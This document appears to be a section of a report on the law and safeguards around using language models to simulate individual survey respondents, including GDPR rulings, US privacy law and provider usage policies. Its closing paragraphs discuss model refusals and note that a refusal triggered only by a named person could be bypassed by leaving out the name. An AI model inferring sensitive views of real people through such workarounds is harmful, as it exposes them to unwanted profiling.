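Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or ethnic origin, among other special categories, unless an exception applies. The prompt describes Joan as Catholic, so the firm needs an exception before the model produces anything, whatever the survey question is about.

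A view on whether abortion should be legal is almost certainly either a political opinion or a philosophical belief. The firm could still argue that a guess doesn't "reveal" her view, but the Court read that word broadly in *OT* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people who ran publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself, because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

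A reader of those declarations could be nearly certain, but the model gave "illegal in most cases" a probability of 45%. Two later rulings make it harder for the firm to rely on that difference. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data about the customer, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

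None of these cases involved a guess as weak as a typical simulated answer. The principle needs a limit, because even a postcode reveals a little about its residents' politics. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), argues that broad readings of "personal data" and "special categories" divert limited compliance resources from the risks that matter most to people. That argument is reasonable for postcodes but helps Joan's firm less, because the firm set out to produce a view on abortion and recorded it as hers.

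### What would make it lawful?

The firm needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent could provide both, but Joan has not consented. Without consent, a private firm would normally rely on *legitimate interests* as its legal basis. The firm must have a lawful interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and the person's rights must not outweigh that interest. EU regulators accept that this basis can cover developing and using AI models in some cases, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains.

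A polling firm has a lawful interest in estimating public opinion, but it probably doesn't need to simulate each person's answers if it could weight the answers it has or ask the model for an overall estimate. The balancing test also considers what people reasonably expect, and someone who declines a survey is unlikely to expect the pollster to simulate her answers.

Even a strong legitimate interest does not lift the ban on using sensitive data. Apart from explicit consent, the most plausible exception is for scientific research and statistics, which must be based on EU or national law. Irish law has a provision of this kind. But Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to work without identifying people whenever their purpose allows it. Under the GDPR's preamble, statistical work should produce aggregate results, and nobody should use the results or the underlying data for decisions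 about a particular person.

A university might satisfy these rules if it simulated thousands of people to estimate a national total and then deleted the individual answers. The firm would struggle to satisfy them if it kept a row for Joan, because it doesn't need that row for a total.

Political parties have more freedom than commercial pollsters under Irish law, which lets parties and election candidates compile data on people's political opinions during electoral activities, subject to safeguards. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has allowed online political advertisers to target people only with data collected from those people, with their explicit consent, and has banned profiling them using special categories of personal data. A party therefore could not lawfully use Joan's simulated answer to choose which online advertisement to show her, although the targeting rule doesn't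 cover letters sent by post.

### What could Joan do about it?

Joan's first difficulty is that she doesn't know the simulated answer exists. Article 14 requires an organisation that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned to tell that person within a month at most. The notice must include the purpose, the legal basis, the source and their rights. In *Másdi* (C-169/23, 2024), a dispute over Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court treated data that an organisation generates itself as data it did not collect from the person. Article 14 therefore appears to cover simulated answers as well as the purchased profile.

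Researchers and statisticians don't have to notify people individually if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair their work. They must still protect people's interests in other ways, for example by publishing the information. This exception could help a university working from millions of records without contact details. The firm can hardly argue that telling Joan would take too much effort, because it wrote to invite her and could have told her in one more paragraph of the invitation.

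Once Joan knows about the simulated answer, she can ask for a copy under Article 15, which covers inferences as well as facts she supplied. Correcting it is harder because, although the GDPR requires data to be accurate, under *Nowak* accuracy depends on the purpose of the record. An exam candidate can't correct his wrong answers afterwards, because they accurately show what he knew at the time. He could complain if someone had mixed up the papers, or if the comments misrecorded the examiner's assessment.

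EU regulators applied similar reasoning to predictions in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. In their example, a doctor's computer puts a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease. The patient never develops it, but the record isn't necessarily inaccurate, because it is only a record of his higher risk. He may still add a statement of his own to the record.

Whether Joan's row is accurate depends on its wording. "The model put a 45% probability on *illegal in most cases*" is true even if she supports legal abortion, but a bare "illegal in most cases" in a column of survey answers is false whatever she thinks, because she gave no answer. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a British version of the GDPR, advises organisations to mark such outputs as statistically informed guesses. The accuracy rule may therefore lead to a better label on Joan's row without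 removing the guess, and if she adds a correction, she reveals her view.

Joan can avoid that problem by objecting under Article 21, which lets her oppose processing based on legitimate interests for reasons related to her situation. The firm must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests, and she can ask it to delete the answer. Her reason could be that she had already declined to give her view, and she could say so without revealing that view. An objection to direct marketing, which would include fundraising letters, needs no reason and always succeeds.

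The law is again more permissive for research and statistics. A researcher can continue despite an objection if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest, and national law can restrict several of these rights where exercising them would seriously impair the research.

Joan could also claim compensation if the unlawful use of her data caused her damage. In the Austrian case the Court held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that the damage need not be serious. Distress over a political label can count as damage if the claimant proves it.

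### When does a guess become a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Recording a simulated survey answer has no such effect. Rejecting a tenant or job applicant because of their simulated answers probably would have one.

An organisation can't necessarily avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to another company. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay loans, and banks decided whether to lend. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a company that sold simulated answers to employers could be responsible for an automated decision if the employers largely based their decisions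 on them, though most polling isn't used to make decisions about individuals.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Under these rules, the firm can make many weak guesses as long as nobody objects. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that EU law protects inferences less effectively than data people hand over, because the rights to see, correct and delete inferences are uncertain or limited. They wanted to move some of the burden onto the organisation that makes the inference.

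Their proposal covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

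The firm would have to defend using Joan's religion to guess her view on abortion, and explain why it needs her individual answer. It would also have to show that the guess is reliable for people who decline surveys, which it can't do by testing the model on people who take part. Joan could win without saying what she thinks, because she would only have to show that the firm had no good grounds for its claim.

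If the firm files the answer and nobody uses it for an important decision, the inference may not be high-risk, and the proposal would then not cover it. A rule that didn't require an important decision would protect Joan better, but it would also make pollsters justify many harmless guesses. A reliability test also would not help someone whose complaint is that the guess is right.

### Changes under negotiation in the EU

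In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation could identify them. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this definition, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and did not match the Court's case law.

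In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on *pseudonymisation*, the replacement of names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Neither version changes much for Joan's firm, because it holds the list that identifies her. The difference matters more to the company that runs the model and to clients who buy rows without names.

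The Council's text on AI could affect the firm more. According to *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, the text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they use personal data "in the context of AI". If so, the first half of the firm's legal problem would be easier to solve. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), is more cautious. It says that AI developers and users may rely on legitimate interests "where appropriate" and must still meet all the other conditions.

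The ban on using sensitive data would remain an obstacle either way. The June draft includes a new exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system incidentally, for example because a developer failed to filter them all out. The exception doesn't cover sensitive data that the purpose requires or that someone supplies to a model in use, such as the word "Catholic" in a persona prompt.

None of this is law yet. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament's position was due in February 2027. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group had paused Parliament's negotiations.

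### How American law differs

If Joan lives in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, her rights depend heavily on her state and on who simulates her. California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to addressing her case directly. It counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes, among other things. A simulated answer about abortion fits that description well.

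California's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see its internal inferences. This applies even when the business drew those inferences from public records that it would not have to disclose. If Joan lived in California, she could therefore ask a large polling company for her simulated answer.

Getting the answer deleted could be harder. The general right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and Joan gave the firm nothing. She can tell the firm not to sell the answer. If the firm counts as a data broker because it sells information about people it has no direct relationship with, she can also use California's Delete Act, which lets residents send one deletion request to all registered brokers.

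The California act also exempts many of the organisations most likely to simulate people. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data trading, so it generally doesn't cover universities, non-profit pollsters or political campaigns. The act gives extra protection to religious and philosophical beliefs but does not list political opinions, so a simulated view on tariffs would receive less protection if it were attributed to a Californian than to someone in Ireland.

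About twenty US states have broad consumer privacy laws, and most of them leave political opinions out of their sensitive categories. Virginia's law exempts non-profits, which it defines to include political organisations. Colorado's law covers non-profits, and its regulations extend protection to sensitive inferences, including those about religion. Inferring from other data that someone is Catholic could therefore require their consent in Colorado, but using their Catholicism to guess their view on abortion might not.

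Federal law becomes relevant if someone uses the answer to decide whether to hire, insure or lend to her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that supply information about people's character or personal characteristics for such decisions, and gives people rights to see and dispute their files. But people may have no claim for damages over an incorrect file that the company hasn't shared. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages over this because the agency had sent their reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose labels nobody outside the agency had seen. Austria's postal company had not shared its label either, yet EU law allowed the man to seek compensation for the distress of knowing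 that it existed.

### What stays out of reach

The GDPR protects Joan best when the firm stores a simulated answer in her row, or when someone uses that answer to make a decision about her. It protects her much less when the answer is never recorded. A canvasser could enter her description into a phone, read the simulated answer, choose an opening line and save nothing. The law covers that use of her data, but if she later asked the campaign for a copy of the answer, the campaign would have none to give her. If the canvasser made the same guess unaided, the GDPR wouldn't apply.

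Storing a digital twin raises a similar difficulty, because Joan can ask for the answers the firm has generated but not for those it could generate tomorrow from the same profile. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that current rules regulate data processing, automated decisions and autonomous actions, and that models of a person's mind also need separate governance before anyone acts on them. EU law already applies to Joan's stored answer before anyone makes a decision with it, so their argument is weaker for that answer than for a twin that can answer a thousand questions on demand.

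A profile of an invented 58-year-old Catholic woman is not personal data, even if it reminds readers of a real woman. The GDPR also does not protect the dead. If someone took the General Social Survey in 1972 and has since died, a researcher could simulate more of their answers without owing them anything under the GDPR.

Data-protection law also does not cover aggregate figures, even when they do the most damage. The landlord who simulated his tenants probably used their personal data when he generated a response for each flat, and they could object to that. But the figure he gave the council, 64% in favour, is not any tenant's personal data. Even if it were false and could lead to all of them losing their homes, none of them could use the right of correction to change it.

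Lawmakers could broaden the definition of personal data to cover such effects, but it is already very broad. Purtova (2018) warns in *The law of everything* that as identification improves and more information affects people, almost all information could plausibly become personal data. The tenants' complaint is about what the council accepts as evidence, and a rule that consultations must count only real responses would address it more directly.

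## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

A polling firm can protect the people whose answers it simulates without waiting for a regulator. It can make its guesses about them less accurate, remove the link between each guess and the person, or limit how anyone uses the guesses. Most safeguards do only one of these, and several protect people who took part in a survey but not those who declined.

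### Giving the model less information

Data minimisation, a principle of the GDPR, means using no more personal data than a purpose requires. Wang and colleagues tested what personal data a simulated survey requires by replacing or shortening the profiles in their prompts. The replacements came from other respondents, census records and a collection of invented personas designed to match the census. Each prompt still contained eight of the respondent's own earlier answers.

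The table gives the median result for the eleven open models on the Pew survey. The middle column compares each version with a prompt that had the earlier answers but no profile.

| Profile in the prompt | Improvement in estimates for the whole sample (points) | Real group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.6% |
| The respondent's own, 15 fields | 0.74 | 41.8% |
| The respondent's own, 10 fields | 1.07 | 40.0% |
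| The respondent's own, 4 fields | 0.75 | 31.3% |
| Another respondent's, 10 fields | 0.38 | 10.7% |
| A census record, 10 fields | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| An invented persona, 4 fields | 0.77 | 18.0% |
| An invented persona, 9 fields | −0.53 | 15.5% |

For totals, a census record or a simple invented persona did about as well as the respondent's own profile. But the estimates were far off without a profile, and no profile improved them by much more than one point.

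Joan never gave the firm any earlier answers, so the runs without them are closer to her case. In those runs, people's own profiles improved the Pew estimates by 10.24 points and shuffled profiles improved them by 10.21. The two figures were bound to be nearly equal because, without earlier answers, shuffling the profiles gives the model the same set of prompts and changes only whose row each answer goes into. The firm would therefore get the same total whether it filed "illegal in most cases" under Joan's name or somebody else's.

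Comparisons between groups did need the real profile. When a prompt combined one person's answers with another's profile, the models reproduced fewer of the real differences between groups than they did with no profile at all. A company that simulates its panel members' answers therefore has some reason to use their real profiles if it wants to compare, say, Catholics with atheists. That reason doesn't extend to people who declined to take part, because the company has no earlier answers to combine with their profiles. It could instead simulate invented people with the right mix of attributes and group the results by those attributes. The comparisons would be about as good as any it could get from Joan's row.

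Replacing a respondent's profile with someone else's reduces accuracy more with some commercial models. The respondent's own 15 fields improved GPT-6.1 Terra's estimates for the whole sample by 2.51 points, while a random person's fields improved them by only 0.82. Claude Haiku 5.5, however, did about as well with a census record as with the same ten fields from the real respondent. A firm that uses GPT-6.1 Terra therefore gets better estimates from real profiles, but has to send them to another company.

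Replacing a person's profile with a substitute also makes the guess about that person worse. Most of the open models predicted people's answers less accurately with a census record in the prompt than with no profile. But if the firm files the result under the person's respondent number, it is still making a claim about her, so the substitution protects her properly only if the firm also drops the number.

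A firm can leave fields out of a profile instead of replacing it. This mainly worsens comparisons between the groups those fields define. When Wang and colleagues cut profiles from 15 fields to ten, removing religion and four others, the share of real religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Across the series of cuts, comparisons by a removed attribute lost 7.6 to 14 percentage points, while comparisons by an attribute still in the profile lost at most 2.5.

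A firm can therefore limit its prompts to the attributes it will use to report results. If it doesn't plan to compare religious groups, it has little reason to put "Catholic" in Joan's prompt, and without that word the model lacks the most obvious cue to her views on abortion. The firm can keep her religion in its own database for weighting.

Shorter profiles don't make people anonymous if the prompt includes their earlier answers, and they don't fully hide the removed attribute. The regression still reproduced half of the religious differences after religion was removed, because the remaining fields and answers are related to religion.

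### An audit on questions people have already answered

A firm can't know in advance which profile a new question needs. Wang and colleagues propose that it find out on old questions, where it has real answers to compare. The firm would:

1. List the estimates it intends to publish and how accurate each has to be.
2. Simulate the old answers with no profile, with each person's own profile and with a random person's profile.
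3. Use the answers from the swapped profiles to check for label-following, with a regression fitted to the same data as the yardstick.
4. Count the real group differences that the model reproduces, misses and reverses, separately for each attribute and type of question.
5. Choose the version that discloses least among those that are accurate enough.

The fourth step matters because an average can hide serious errors. In the Pew survey, adding profiles lowered the average error of Llama 3.1 8B's group comparisons by 1.9 points, but the model reversed 104 more differences between groups than it did without them.

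The audit itself puts privacy at risk, because the firm has to run many real records through a model before it knows whether doing so is justified. It could reduce that risk by testing on its own machines, or on data that are already public. Wang and colleagues warn that the audit could become a formality. Passing it doesn't show that the model will do well on new questions, or for people like Joan who never answered the old ones.

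### Correcting the total with a few real answers

If no version is accurate enough, the firm can interview a small sample and use the answers to correct the simulation. Wei and Zhu's correction gave the model's predictions full weight. A more flexible version gives them a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = w × average simulated answer in the large group + average of (real answer − w × simulated answer) in the small sample

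In the earlier example, giving the predictions full weight changed the participants' 60% to an estimate of 61%. With a weight of 0.3, the same predictions (66% for the census file and 65% for the participants) give 60 + 0.3 × (66 − 65), or 60.3%. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the participants' 60%. The method uses the small sample to choose the weight that should give the most precise estimate.

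Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used real answers to correct averages estimated from simulated ones. They tested this on three American survey questions: how many calories people had consumed in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions. They simulated answers in four ways, some with prompts alone and some with fine-tuned models. Before correction, the four methods' estimates were off by 35% to 86%, averaged over the three questions. Correction with 100 real answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%.

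Most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. The average weight on the simulated answers was about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. Adding the simulated answers improved precision about as much as one to seven extra interviews would have, depending on the method. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulated answers full weight, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 real answers alone.

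This method helps protect privacy because it can produce a sound total without an accurate answer for anybody. The correction changes only the estimated total and leaves every simulated answer as biased as before. The large group can come from a census file, so it doesn't need to include Joan. The firm has to simulate answers for the people it interviewed, but it can delete those simulated answers once it has calculated the average error.

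This version requires recruiting and paying 100 people for each new question. Correcting the overall average can also increase the error for a particular group. On the calorie question, the error fell in six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Like Wei and Zhu's version, this one can't correct for differences between people who take part and people who decline.

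### Local models, totals and deletion

Running a model on the firm's own machines keeps Joan's profile away from an outside company. The loss of accuracy may be small, since GPT-6.1 Terra did no better on group differences than the best open model. The firm has to buy or rent suitable hardware and employ people who can run it, which is much harder for a small pollster than for a university with a computing centre. The benefit to Joan is limited, because a local model can just as easily generate a view under her name.

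Keeping only totals protects Joan more, because her simulated answer is no longer linked to her. The firm's software could add each simulated answer to a running count without ever saving it in a person's row. The firm would still have to avoid publishing totals for very small groups. A separate figure for widowed 58-year-old vets in Joan's county would reveal her simulated answer, because she is the only person in that group.

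Comparing two totals that each look safe can also reveal one person's simulated answer. Suppose the firm reports that 13 of 20 simulated women in a group favour restrictions, then removes Joan and reports 12 of 19. Anyone who knows that only Joan was removed can work out that her simulated answer was in favour. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. Adding random noise to the totals, as in differential privacy, makes the subtraction unreliable, but it also makes figures for small groups less precise.

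Deleting the rows also prevents anyone from later looking for reversed group differences, trying another weighting or investigating a strange result. A firm can partly make up for this by planning its comparisons in advance and keeping the prompt template, the model version and the error counts from its audit. It should also delete Joan's profile, or at least bar staff from running it again.

### Leaving decliners out

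The most direct way to protect Joan is a rule that the firm does not simulate anyone who declined. The rule stops the firm from inferring her answers, though anyone else who has her profile could still infer them just as well. The firm's database would have to distinguish a refusal from a question it never asked, and its software would have to leave a refused answer blank instead of treating the gap as an error.

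The firm loses very little information, but its file no longer looks complete. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 invited women took part and 60 of them supported insurance cover for abortion. The firm could assume that between 30% and 70% of the other 900 would have said yes, instead of guessing each woman's answer. Overall support would then be between 33% and 69%. That range is uncomfortably wide for a client who wanted one number, but it includes the true figure of 42%, and the firm can calculate the range without attributing a view to anyone.

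A rule about people who declined to take part does not protect the neighbour whom the firm never contacted. To protect her too, the firm would need permission before simulating any real person, as under layered consent.

### Contracts with clients

If a firm does sell individual rows, its contract can forbid the buyer from matching them with names, reselling them or using them to choose whom to contact. These terms restrict how the buyer uses the data, but they don't remove the guess about a person or its link to that person. Data archives already impose conditions on researchers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that archives and ethics boards should also ask which estimates need people's records and what evidence supports that need.

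Contracts that limit how clients use simulated answers are easy to write but hard to enforce. The person whose answers are simulated hasn't signed the contract and probably doesn't know about it. If a campaign breaks it, that person receives a fundraising letter that looks like any other. Companies that rent out mailing lists detect misuse by planting decoy addresses and watching what arrives there, and a seller of simulated answers could do the same. Selling clients only totals is safer, because totals are of no use for picking out an individual.

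### What people can do for themselves

People who write online could try to reveal less about themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can tell what a model will infer from a text and rewrite the text to prevent the inference. They showed 240 American adults four short artificial comments each. Every comment allowed a model to infer one personal attribute of its writer, such as occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes.

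In 48% of cases, participants recognised the attribute that the model could infer. Random ratings would have succeeded in 40%. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). They also often expected the model to infer things that it couldn't.

The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to hide that attribute without changing the comment's meaning. Only 28% of their rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time. Among comments in which it detected something to change, Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general.

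Failed rewrites often changed the words but kept the clue. The model inferred that one commenter was a taxi driver from the phrase "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still guessed the job. Another participant hid an MBA by writing "my degree". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked least often (37%), while making details more general worked 67% of the time. The researchers had picked the sample to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so these percentages can be used to compare approaches but overstate how often each would normally work.

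The task was easier than real life in one respect, because participants knew which attribute to hide. But they may have tried less hard than they would have with their own secrets. Having a chatbot rewrite the text makes it more likely that the attribute stays hidden, but it means showing the original to a model.

None of this helps Joan, because her profile came from a list. Even if she stopped posting, the firm would still know that she is 58, Catholic and lives in a rural area.

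### What the model companies allow

A firm that uses a commercial model must follow the provider's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their personal traits, including "profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". Read literally, this rule covers Joan's persona prompt. The policies also ban political campaigning, though OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some of its restrictions.

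The wording of the usage policies favours Joan's reading, because they mention personal traits as well as biometric data. A firm might still argue for a narrower reading, limited to biometric data, because several neighbouring items in the policies closely resemble practices banned by the EU's AI Act, such as reading emotions at work. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes that law's ban on inferring political opinions or religious beliefs as a ban on inferring them from biometric data, such as faces.

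Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, is more permissive on this point. Its ban on inferring political opinions and religious beliefs applies only to biometric data. The policy also bans combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without people's knowledge and agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". A firm that sold Joan's simulated answer could therefore argue that ordinary polling is not a prohibited use. The firm would still have to obey privacy law, as the policy separately requires.

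Anthropic has also relaxed its rules for campaigns. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described an earlier policy that prohibited voter and campaign targeting. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new policy drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The new policy still prohibits deceiving voters and suppressing turnout by deception or intimidation. A campaign that used Joan's simulated answer to choose an honest message for her might comply with it.

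Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids tracking people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent. It has no specific rule against inferring someone's traits, so it adds little to what the law already requires.

Model providers would struggle to enforce even a clear ban on simulating real people, because a prompt about "a 58-year-old Catholic woman living in a rural county" looks the same whether she is real or invented. If a firm runs an open model on its own machines, no provider sees the prompt. This keeps the woman's profile from an outside company, but that company might have objected to the simulation if it had seen the prompt.

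A model could refuse to answer as a real person. Wang and colleagues gave two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model real respondents' profiles, including their religion, and reported no refusals. But they weren't testing for refusals. The profiles had no names, and the questions were about economic matters. For the OpenAI models, they also counted only the probabilities of the letters for the survey's answer options, so they could have missed signs of refusal.

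A proper test would ask a model the same sensitive question about a named person, a real person's profile with the name left out, and an invented profile. A model that refused to answer in all three cases would block ordinary silicon sampling. If it refused only when the person was named, a firm could get round this by leaving out the name, as Joan's firm already does.
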